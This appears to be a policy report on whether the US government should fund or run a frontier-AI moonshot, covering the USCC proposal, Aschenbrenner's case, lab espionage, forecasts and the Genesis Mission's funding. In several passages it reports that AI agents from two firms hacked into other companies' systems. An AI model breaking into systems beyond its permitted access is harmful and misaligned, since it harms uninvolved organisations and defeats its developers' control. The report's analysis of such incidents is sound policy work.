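# Government-led AI moonshots for national security: failure tolerance, business cases and the record of earlier public programmes

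## What a government AI moonshot is, and who builds frontier AI today

A government AI moonshot is a programme in which the state would fund and direct ambitious work on frontier AI, usually for national security. The word comes from the Apollo programme. President John F. Kennedy declared at Rice University in 1962 that the United States would land on the Moon by the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 did so in 1969. In 2024 a US congressional commission proposed an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

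In this report, a moonshot is a research programme that a public body directs, with an ambitious goal, large funding, a deadline and a real chance of failure. Technology companies now call their own projects moonshots too, but this definition excludes private projects, however ambitious, as well as public grant schemes with no deadline.

Tom Kalil, who spent 16 years on science and economic policy in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, has a longer list of conditions. In an interview for HKS Student Policy Review's *From Moonshots to Stagnation*, he said a moonshot needs a credible route to the goal (which teleportation lacks), a reason to act now, effects that reach many people, and a story simple enough to win support. To illustrate the need for a simple story, he described a neuroscientists' proposal that made no progress until he and Barack Obama's speechwriters summarized it as "mapping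 the human brain". Congress then gave the National Institutes of Health's part of the project ten years of dedicated funding, which Kalil says it almost never does.

Everyone could tell whether Apollo had succeeded, another advantage that neither list mentions. AI has no comparable finish line. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the target moves while the programme runs. A model that would have led the field when the money was approved may be ordinary by the time it is ready. Official usage is narrower. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), an executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the results determine which systems count as a "covered frontier model".

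AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an even worse target. Definitions vary, but the term means AI at least as capable as people at most or all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed that the model likely marked the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). The company was judging its own product by its own definition, but its claim shows why AGI would be a difficult goal for a public programme. If OpenAI is right, a private firm has already reached that goal. Anyone who disagrees needs a test that outsiders can apply before any money is spent.

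### Four roles for a government

"Government-led" can describe very different arrangements. A state can take at least four roles in developing a technology, which differ in who owns the result and who pays when the work fails.

| Role | What the state does | Who usually owns the result | Who bears the loss if the work fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner and builder | Sets the goal and runs the work, with its own staff and hired contractors | The state | The taxpayer |
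| Funder | Pays firms or laboratories to pursue a public goal | The firm or laboratory, subject to the contract | Mostly the taxpayer |
| First customer | Buys early, or promises to buy | The firm | Mostly the firm, if payment waits for delivery |
| Coordinator | Brings agencies and firms together and aligns their work | Whoever built it | Whoever paid for it |

Apollo is the standard example of the state as owner and builder, because the government set the goal, ran the programme and was accountable for the outcome.

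Kalil's example of the government as funder is early mRNA vaccine research at Moderna, a private firm. Dan Wattendorf, a programme manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran a programme that helped to fund this work years before COVID-19. During the Ebola outbreak, Kalil helped to find emergency money for the programme over the opposition of three federal health bodies, and he credits it with a "running start" in the later pandemic. He is describing his own success, so he may overstate the benefit.

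National security agencies already buy AI. In June 2026 they received 120 days to update their purchasing rules so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A government can also make an advance purchase commitment, which is a promise to buy a product on stated terms if someone succeeds in making it. Frontier Climate, a private scheme whose members include Stripe, Meta and Alphabet, made a similar promise to buy $1 billion of permanent carbon removal, which gave start-ups a market to build for.

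The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that President Donald Trump announced in October 2026, is a current example of the coordinator's role.

A government can hold several roles at once, but ownership probably matters more for AI than it did for rockets. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds the weights can copy the model and run it at will. Two people who both want a "government-led" programme may still disagree on whether a ministry or a company should hold them.

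### Two meanings of "risk tolerance"

Advocates of public research, who often complain that governments tolerate too little risk, mean something different by "risk" than critics of AI development, who complain that the industry tolerates too much.

Failure tolerance is the willingness to fund projects that may not work and to stop them without treating the loss as misconduct. ARPA-H, a federal health research agency created in 2022 on DARPA's model, backs one project that uses AI to match every approved drug against every known disease, and another to print organs on demand. Some of its projects will fail, and the public will lose the money and time spent on them.

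Safety risk tolerance is the level of possible harm to people or the state that a programme accepts. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Those companies had never agreed to take part in any research.

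With AI, safety risk can rise with success. A model that turns out too weak only wastes its budget, but one that works may be dangerous because it works. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the extreme version to the Associated Press in CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He said the companies themselves tell everyone there is a good chance human life ends if they succeed in creating superintelligence, meaning AI beyond the human level. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Whoever is right, a model that is better at finding software flaws is more useful to an attacker.

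A programme can therefore have a high tolerance for failure and a low tolerance for safety risk. For example, an agency might fund ten unproven approaches, expect most of them to fail, and keep all ten inside a sealed facility until outside testers have cleared them. Suppose instead that a crash programme, meaning a centralised project that spends heavily to reach one goal as fast as possible, has a single design and a deadline the president has announced on television. Its tolerance for failure is low, which gives its managers a motive to cut short a safety test that might delay them. Some failure tolerance may even be necessary for safety, because an agency that can cancel a disappointing project without scandal will find it easier to cancel a dangerous one.

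Officials also use "risk" in a third sense, to mean the danger that a rival will be first. "The risk of not being first is high", said Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence and head of the new task force, in a remark that Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes from The Wall Street Journal. That danger is a reason to move quickly, but it doesn't settle how much money to lose or how much harm to accept.

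### The position in December 2026

Private firms build the frontier models, largely with private capital. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company called its "new frontier model" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The AI commentator thezvi agreed in *AI #197* that it was the latest frontier model, but complained that it had become less useful in several ways and kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5, from the rival firm Anthropic.

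Federal policy assumes that private companies will build frontier AI. The June order aims to give the government an "early look" at certain powerful models before release, through a voluntary framework, and the House Republican Policy Committee stresses in its summary that it creates no mandatory licensing. The government would have less need for this early access if it had frontier models of its own. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, warns in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that government may fall too far behind the private sector to play its part in the AI race. Yet its proposed remedies include some that treat the government as a customer, such as hiring experts who know which systems to buy and speeding up the use of those systems in federal agencies.

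On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the document's only mention of making these steps mandatory: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

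Until someone does, the accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, Hindustan Times reported. The accord appoints no common government auditor and prescribes no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It covers only safety, and none of its four layers commits public money or sets a research goal.

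On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as far as the law allows. In American official documents since then, the phrase covers AI in general, including systems far short of the superintelligence that worries Russell. The order also called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days.

Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. He described its task as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" so that America keeps its lead, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, Clayton heads the force alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer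 and the director of the federal personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. As announced, the force will not build AI itself, and Financial Express reports that it will not function as an AI research laboratory.

Later news has not altered that. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own, which will serve as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains. Attorney General Todd Blanche said at the launch that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", a line that Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes and that points away from a state laboratory. In mid-November a commentary in Mint, Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*,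 described Clayton's job as drawing up plans for responding to AI-enabled threats, which is still planning work. As far as press coverage to early December shows, the Force had received neither a budget of its own nor authority to build. (The Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science, is separate.)

The Force could still recommend something larger. It has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the role the federal government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

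Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January, which gives them leverage over government funding (St. George, 2026, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*). *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, put the Senate majority at 54 to 44 or better and the House gain at 30 seats or more. A moonshot would need appropriations from Congress, probably for several years, and Trump keeps his veto, so it would need support from both parties.

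The leading ideas in the AI bills now in circulation include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", according to CityNews, but there is no consensus yet on which could become law. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. None of these proposals would have the government build a model. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", so a programme promoted only as a way to speed up AI may struggle to win votes. A programme promoted as a way to put a dangerous technology under public control might do better, though nobody has yet put that to a vote.

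### Three positions and what divides them

One view is that government should build frontier AI systems itself, in a central project that it owns and directs. A second is that it should fund missions with stated public goals and let private firms and laboratories do much of the work. A third is that it should run no central project and leave frontier models to the firms that already build them.

Four questions divide them:

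1. Does the record of earlier public programmes, from Apollo to the computing projects that fell short, give reason to expect success with AI?
2. How many failed projects can a public body fund before its political support gives way?
3. Would the programme deliver enough that firms would not have delivered anyway to justify its cost?
4. What terms would persuade private firms to take part, given that they already hold the leading models?

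## The case for government building frontier AI itself

The best-known official proposal for a central project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024 its 12 members unanimously approved the *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation, of 32, asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

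### What the Commission asked for

The recommendation takes up less than a page of USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). It defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people at everything would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which describes something closer to superintelligence. Officials could therefore disagree about whether the project had finished.

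Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items the AI industry needs.

A DX rating is the Pentagon's top procurement priority. Under Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to accept certain defence and energy orders and fill them ahead of other work. The federal procurement rules on *Priorities and Allocations* set two levels of priority. Suppliers must put DO-rated orders ahead of unrated ones, and DX-rated orders ahead of both. According to a guide for companies from NDIA, a defence industry association, the vast majority of Pentagon contracts carry a DO rating, but very few programmes receive DX.

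Suppose a maker of electrical transformers has a two-year queue of orders from commercial data centres. A DX-rated order would go to the front, and the commercial customers would wait longer because the rating doesn't add to the supply of scarce equipment. Some of the delay would fall on AI firms outside the project.

The recommendation doesn't specify a sum, a deadline, a lead agency or who would own the model's weights. Despite the Manhattan Project label, the money would go to private companies under contract. That could produce a state-owned system built by contractors, or a very large subsidy for firms that keep what they build. The word "acquiring" suggests state ownership, but Congress would have to write that into the contracts. The proposal was still under discussion after the change of administration, and in February 2025 Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners, Randall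 Schriver and Michael Kuiken, about its prospects.

### Four premises

The Commission gave few reasons for its recommendation. The fullest argument for a government project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. By his account, reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated that as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he has a financial interest in others sharing his forecast.

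His argument and the related ones rest on four premises: AGI is near, it will be strategically decisive, a rival may get it first, and private firms cannot protect it.

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", but his prediction of what would follow matters more to the case for government building AI itself. He argues that once AI systems can do AI research, hundreds of millions of copies could work on it at once and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. A government that waited for proof of AGI before acting might then have only months before far stronger systems appeared.

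Events since then have probably strengthened this premise. If OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra is right, AGI arrived even earlier than his date. But an early arrival would also make a new state project harder to justify. Firms would have reached AGI with private capital, and the government would start behind them, before Congress had passed a budget for the project.

The claim that AGI is decisive is harder to check. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of months could settle a military conflict and that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. The Commission was more cautious. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), the chapter behind its recommendation, argued that a lead in key technologies would tip the balance of power, particularly where the first mover gains a lasting advantage. No event in 2025 or 2026 tested either claim directly.

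*Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a later paper from one of the Commission's own working groups, complicates the idea of a single race to a single model. It argues that open models reduce the computing power a factory needs to use AI well, so Chinese manufacturers can gather valuable industrial data at scale while depending less and less on the most advanced chips. If that is right, the United States could build the best model in the world and still lose ground in manufacturing, and a crash programme for AGI would not help.

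Whether China might get there first is a separate matter, and the Commission's own evidence was mixed. It found in 2024 that the United States led in AI models and in total computing power, and that America and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips. Its concern was what would happen if China overcame its problems, and it had a precedent in Project 596, the national programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. (The same chapter blames state direction for inefficiencies in Chinese innovation, which sits oddly beside a proposal for a state programme in Washington.)

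*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, put more emphasis on the danger. The project, a think tank concerned with technological competition with China, conceded that American firms led in frontier model performance but judged China better organised to pursue AGI. It cited two Beijing institutes whose stated goal was AGI, and reports that a model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also noted that China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, twice the American figure.

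That was the position in early 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the American company was still at the frontier, and it had built the model without a national project. The fear that China would get there first has therefore not come true so far, but the race isn't over, and a lead in released models is little evidence of what a rival has stolen.

### The argument from espionage

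Theft may be the strongest of the four premises, and it is the subject of *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Harris and Harris work at Gladstone AI, which studies frontier AI security. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of its work.

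Harris and Harris write that "until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose". American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies can, so the Chinese government might know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does. An American company's breakthrough could strengthen China's security services before it strengthened America's.

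They also describe how a theft might go. Chinese intelligence notices that an American laboratory is close to superintelligence, copies what it needs, and then sabotages the laboratory's further work in a way that looks like bad luck. Chinese companies finish the job with the stolen material, so the American firm that believed it was winning by moving fast has done most of the work for its rival.

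The documented cases in the report include a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, a phishing campaign against OpenAI employees, and the theft of a cryptographic key from Microsoft. These cases show that attackers are trying and sometimes succeed. The more serious claim, that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, comes from unnamed insiders, so readers cannot check it.

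One former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris a different explanation for the poor security. He guessed that the company understands the danger but expects only a light penalty for a breach, whereas it would lose everything if it fell behind in the race. If he is right, heavy penalties might fix much of the problem without a state laboratory. Harris and Harris recommend steps the government could take immediately, with or without a national project.

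Developments in 2026 both strengthen and weaken the case for government building frontier AI itself. The hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents strengthens the argument that firms cannot always control what they build, but it was a failure of containment and doesn't show whether a foreign state can steal the weights. On the other side, if firms cooperate with the early access that the June order seeks, Washington will know more about their work than it did in 2025.

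### From guarding a laboratory to running one

Someone could accept all four premises and conclude only that the state should guard private laboratories, as it guards other sensitive sites. In *The Project*, the fourth part of his series, Aschenbrenner gives further reasons for putting the government in charge.

He argues that a laboratory with adequate security would hardly still be a private company. Researchers would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a sealed facility for classified material) and give up some of their freedom to leave. The data centres would need physical protection that only a government can provide.

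He also thinks an elected government should control superintelligence if it is at first the most powerful weapon in existence, because democracies long ago decided that elected governments control the military. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise", he writes. He warns that a chief executive with such a system might be able to overthrow the government, and he thinks the AI laboratories' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He trusts courts, constitutional limits and generals who refuse illegal orders to restrain the state. His critics think that concentrating the same power in government would also be dangerous.

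His less familiar argument is about safety. Suppose that tests of a new system give ambiguous warnings and the project's leaders want to delay the next training run by three months. On the same day, intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current weights and is pressing ahead. A company under commercial pressure has little reason to wait, and if it did, another would take its place. A national project with a clear lead could "spend some of our lead" on safety work. He says regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, but he expects the situation to change every week.

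This depends on the project having a lead and on its leaders being willing to use it. Aschenbrenner admits that he isn't confident a government would handle such decisions competently. He says he is mainly predicting that Washington will take charge, whether or not anyone recommends it.

He expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI system autonomously hacking critical systems, to bring in the national security state. He thought the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and that some form of project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028. The hacking incidents of 2026 resemble a mild form of the shock he had in mind, and Washington responded with a voluntary accord and a coordinating task force. His forecast runs until the end of 2028, but a shock of this size did not produce the reaction he predicted.

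### One project or several

Supporters of a central project disagree about what it would look like. Aschenbrenner wants to combine the West's scientists and chips in one effort. He doesn't expect most researchers to become government employees, and compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He imagines a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI laboratories, which would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and the Senate would confirm the project's senior officials. Companies could develop civilian products later, as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

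The Special Competitive Studies Project proposes funding several moonshots in parallel. It argues that AGI is not purely a contest of hardware, so the country can make more than one attempt, and that a mixture of approaches raises the chance that one will work. One moonshot would be a world-class computing cluster on a military base near Washington. The president's AI adviser would oversee it and a general would lead it, an arrangement modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme for COVID-19 vaccines. A six-month steering committee would set up the wider programme.

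Parallel projects can tolerate one that fails, whereas a merged laboratory leaves no American competitor to fall back on. But parallel projects also divide the best researchers and create more sites to guard, and if both sets of premises are true, spies need to break into only one site. The memo calls its measures affordable without giving a total, so it's hard to say how many frontier-scale attempts they are meant to include. It takes no position on whether to nationalise AI firms, but asks the government to clarify its role.

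### What a project would need

Most versions of the case begin with a secure site. Harris and Harris say work on a fully secure, one-gigawatt data centre may have to start within months if the most aggressive forecasts are right. They don't think the government could add the security afterwards. A military base would help because the land is already guarded and, the Special Competitive Studies Project argues, permits and military engineers would be quicker to obtain there.

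A site drawing one gigawatt all year would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or roughly 0.2% of American electricity generation in 2022. That would not strain national supply, but delivering so much power to one place quickly would be difficult. Several parallel projects, or the far larger build-out that Aschenbrenner describes, could strain national supply.

Chips are a harder constraint. Factories in Taiwan fabricate and package most AI chips, and American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components that an adversary could use for surveillance or sabotage. Harris and Harris warn that a project built from the existing supply chain could embed Chinese devices in the facility it was meant to protect. They still favour going ahead with partial safeguards, since moving production to the United States would take years. A DX rating would require American suppliers to prioritise the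 project's orders, but it presumably couldn't compel a factory in Taiwan to do the same.

The project would also need staff with security clearances. Aschenbrenner puts the core research team at a few hundred people. Harris and Harris write that Chinese nationals make up a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier laboratories, and that Beijing also pressures people with family or money in China, including US citizens. Strict vetting would therefore exclude some of the people most able to do the work, and such a small team could absorb few of these losses. This may be the proposal's most serious practical conflict, because the security concerns that justify the project would also reduce the number of researchers it could hire.

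Finally, the government would need authority over private laboratories. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets it put its orders ahead of other customers' and perhaps make a firm accept a contract it doesn't want. The projects described above require much more than that. The priority rules do not let the government take ownership of a company's weights or merge two competitors, and they were not written to stop researchers from quitting. The president would have to persuade either the firms or Congress to get most of these things, as well as the money.

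### How likely is a government project?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports forecasts of how likely the US government is to build frontier AI itself. At a three-hour online workshop, held before 2026, eleven people made forecasts, exchanged their reasons and then revised their numbers. Six were professional forecasters, and five were specialists in US AI policy with experience in places such as the Pentagon, the CIA, an energy department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

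The organisers defined a threshold called AIR-10 rather than use the word AGI. An AIR-10 system makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms and designs. One could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 and others one week with the new system, then asking judges who don't know which teams had the new system to compare the results.

They counted a project as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped, acquired the finished model and controlled how to use its copy. Buying an AIR-10 system after a company had built it would not qualify, nor would merely having the power to halt training.

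Participants gave an average probability of 34% that a government-led project would build the first AIR-10 system, assuming that someone in the United States built it by the end of 2035. The policy specialists averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants also divided the total among five forms of project.

| Form of project | Probability | A reason in favour | A reason against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
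| Consortium of two or more laboratories under government leadership | 14% | Washington avoids picking a winner and draws on expertise across the industry | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One private laboratory under a voluntary contract | 9% | The firm gets money, and perhaps legal protection, for work it already wants to do | The government would have to pick a winner |
| A government laboratory from start to finish | 4% | Washington could ban private AGI research and hire the researchers | Government laboratories are far behind in talent and computing power |
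| Nationalisation midway through development | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for drastic action | Politicians and the public would probably oppose it |
| Legal compulsion of one private laboratory | 3% | A rival's advance could force a quick response | Companies are already trying to build the system |

Arrangements in which the state would run the laboratory itself, from the start or after a takeover, total only 8%. Most of the 34% comes from arrangements in which private laboratories would keep doing much of the work, as Aschenbrenner also imagines for his project.

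National security was the most common reason participants gave for a higher estimate, especially if China seemed close to matching American AI. But four participants expected the US government to prefer a supporting role, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise anything. Three thought the government would simply acquire a system once one existed. The argument about timing is probably stronger at the end of 2026, since no project has started.

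Historical data suggested a higher probability. The organisers classified 35 American innovations by whether the government had led them, and sorted them into five overlapping groups. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the past advances in AI. With all five groups weighted equally, the organisers' model gave a 59% chance of a government-led AIR-10. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing these data, but they ended well below 59%.

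I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 34%, since the participants' average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Discussion barely changed anyone's mind. The estimate is conditional on a breakthrough in the United States by 2035, so the unconditional chance of a successful government project must be lower. If such a project did succeed, the group thought civilian control about as likely as control by the military or intelligence agencies, which it put at 46%.

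### A standing public laboratory, or a takeover

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper by Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House official Alex Pascal, calls for the state to build permanent public AI capacity rather than enter a race. Their "public AI" has two parts: AI infrastructure that the public funds, owns and runs alongside the private industry, and rules for private AI firms like those that govern public utilities.

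The proposal divides AI into four layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. The government would build more public data centres, train models on its own cloud, organise public data for security and other public uses, and hire many more AI specialists. The existing federal pilot, the National AI Research Resource, gives researchers access to computing power and data, but the proposal describes it as too small and not truly public.

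Staff are central to the plan. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that federal agencies have contracted out technical work for years and lost the ability to judge it, and that the results include expensive consultants and the failed launch of the Affordable Care Act website. Public employees who build AI systems themselves would also be better at telling whether a private system is worth buying, even if the public models never matched the best private ones.

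A standing laboratory of this kind isn't a moonshot, because it has no deadline or endpoint. The case for it also needs fewer of the four premises. AI must matter to national security and dependence on a few dominant companies must be risky, but AGI need not be near and no rival need be close behind. The laboratory also promises less, because a public body that pays government salaries may struggle to reach the frontier at all. That might not matter for some classified work, but it would matter a great deal if the purpose were to control the most dangerous system in the world.

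Nationalisation offers a quicker route to the frontier, since the state would take over a laboratory already there. It would gain the weights, the computing contracts and perhaps the buildings. The leading AI proposals in Congress at the end of 2026 don't call for nationalisation, and *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* found no examples of it among its 35 historical cases. One of the workshop's participants warned that many employees might resign in protest. The government would still have the weights, but it would have to find other people who could build the next model.

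## The case for public missions carried out with private firms

A government can also leave general AI models to the companies that already build them and fund a mission programme, which is a set of projects with particular goals, such as cheaper nuclear reactors or earlier detection of epidemics. This avoids the mass resignations that nationalisation might provoke, because researchers stay with their employers, but the government does not own the most capable systems.

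### Apollo or Warp Speed as the model

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, replied directly to the US-China Commission's proposal. They agree that the United States needs AGI, but they object to copying a secret military effort that had a single use. They don't object to the expense. By their estimate, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of national output a year, or $100 billion today.

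Their main reason is that they expect AGI to resemble electricity more than the atomic bomb. They reject the idea of a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage just by existing. Drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they argue that technological power depends mostly on how widely a country uses an invention. How well hospitals, small businesses and army units use AI would then matter more than who built the best model.

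They also worry that secret, military AGI could make the public suspicious, as nuclear power did. By their count, nuclear power has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with weapons helped to turn the public against it. A contest to build data centres and power stations would also favour China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.

Chessen and Martell would therefore spend much of the money on spreading AI through the economy, for example by setting up local offices to advise small businesses, like the ones that help farmers. Their programme would also pay for uses of AI in education and health care, technical approaches that companies neglect, safety research, shared data and new power stations. They would combine this spending with careful diplomacy with China.

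Apollo is an imperfect precedent for this. Chessen and Martell borrow its openness and wide benefits, but none of the aims they list is equivalent to a Moon landing. Openness also does little to prevent espionage. They want better protection for expensive models, but an open programme that left the weights in private laboratories would still have to pay for that protection.

The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposed a lighter arrangement in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). The government would define AIR-10, a system that speeds up AI research tenfold, and set the tests for it. It would also fund a few moonshots in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing power, and protect the work from foreign spies. The Special Competitive Studies Project used Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine programme, as a model for a government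 computing cluster, so readers can't infer from the name "Warp Speed" who would own the result.

Laye was "certain" that this would produce AIR-10 within a year, but he gave no budget and no technical argument. He also left out the vaccine programme's most powerful incentive, large orders for products that did not yet work. He wrote that the forecasting workshop on AIR-10 had confirmed that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible, although its participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34%.

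### The Genesis Mission

The main American example of a mission programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the two differ greatly in design. The Genesis Mission's purpose is to apply AI to science, and the order does not direct anyone to build AGI or any other general model. The administration aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

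The secretary of energy runs the mission inside the Department of Energy, while the president's science adviser leads it across government. The department's national laboratories, which grew out of the Manhattan Project, hold supercomputers, large scientific instruments and decades of data. The order requires the secretary to connect these with AI agents, robotic laboratories and models trained for particular sciences in an "American Science and Security Platform". A materials researcher could, for example, train a model on federal measurements, use it to propose a new alloy, have a robotic laboratory make and test the alloy, and feed the results back into the model.

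The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The order provided no money and made the work subject to "available appropriations".

Companies take part in two ways. Some join research teams, which typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government gets rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Others join the Genesis Mission Consortium, whose members contribute computing power, expertise or AI tokens (the units of text in which firms measure use of their models) and get access to the department's data and facilities. At least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had signed agreements by the time the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. The consortium had about 70 members in November 2026,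 according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

Japan became the first foreign partner in June 2026. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) confirms that each country intends to invest the reported $500 million over five years, if its future budgets allow. Eleven joint teams will work on subjects such as fusion, quantum science and robotic laboratories.

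### What the $5 billion pays for

In July 2026 the administration announced "more than $5 billion" for the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the sum as commitments by more than 15 federal agencies, which will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. The sum is not the price of the 278 projects that the administration announced the same day.

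The projects cost far less. They came from a competition that the Department of Energy opened in March (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). Phase I awards pay $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months' work, and successful teams can compete for Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years. The AAU, an association of research universities, quotes an article in *Science* as saying that all but one of the July winners received Phase I money. The exception is a $60 million nuclear project, which received four times the Phase II maximum in the March call. The 278 awards would total between $200 million and $270 million.

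The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) adds that selection did not commit the department to pay, because each team still had to negotiate terms. It calls the response the largest in the department's history but gives no number. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and director of the mission, put it at more than 5,000 proposals, according to MeriTalk. In October the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announced 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million and six more in Phase I, which brought the year's total to 297, or less than 6% of proposals.

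Much of the money isn't new. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that the department had already announced $320 million for AI-for-science work in December 2025, largely at national laboratories. IFP found that most of the funding for both this and the March competition came from the department's regular appropriations. A 2025 spending law added $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Even if the department had spent all $265 million on these two rounds, it would have covered only about 43% of their combined total.

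The Pentagon could become a much larger contributor than the Energy Department. According to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), the Pentagon said it was "on track" to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget. NASA's administrator estimated his agency's share at over $100 million in the next few years. These are statements of intent, and the announcements don't separate new money from funding for existing research that now carries the Genesis name.

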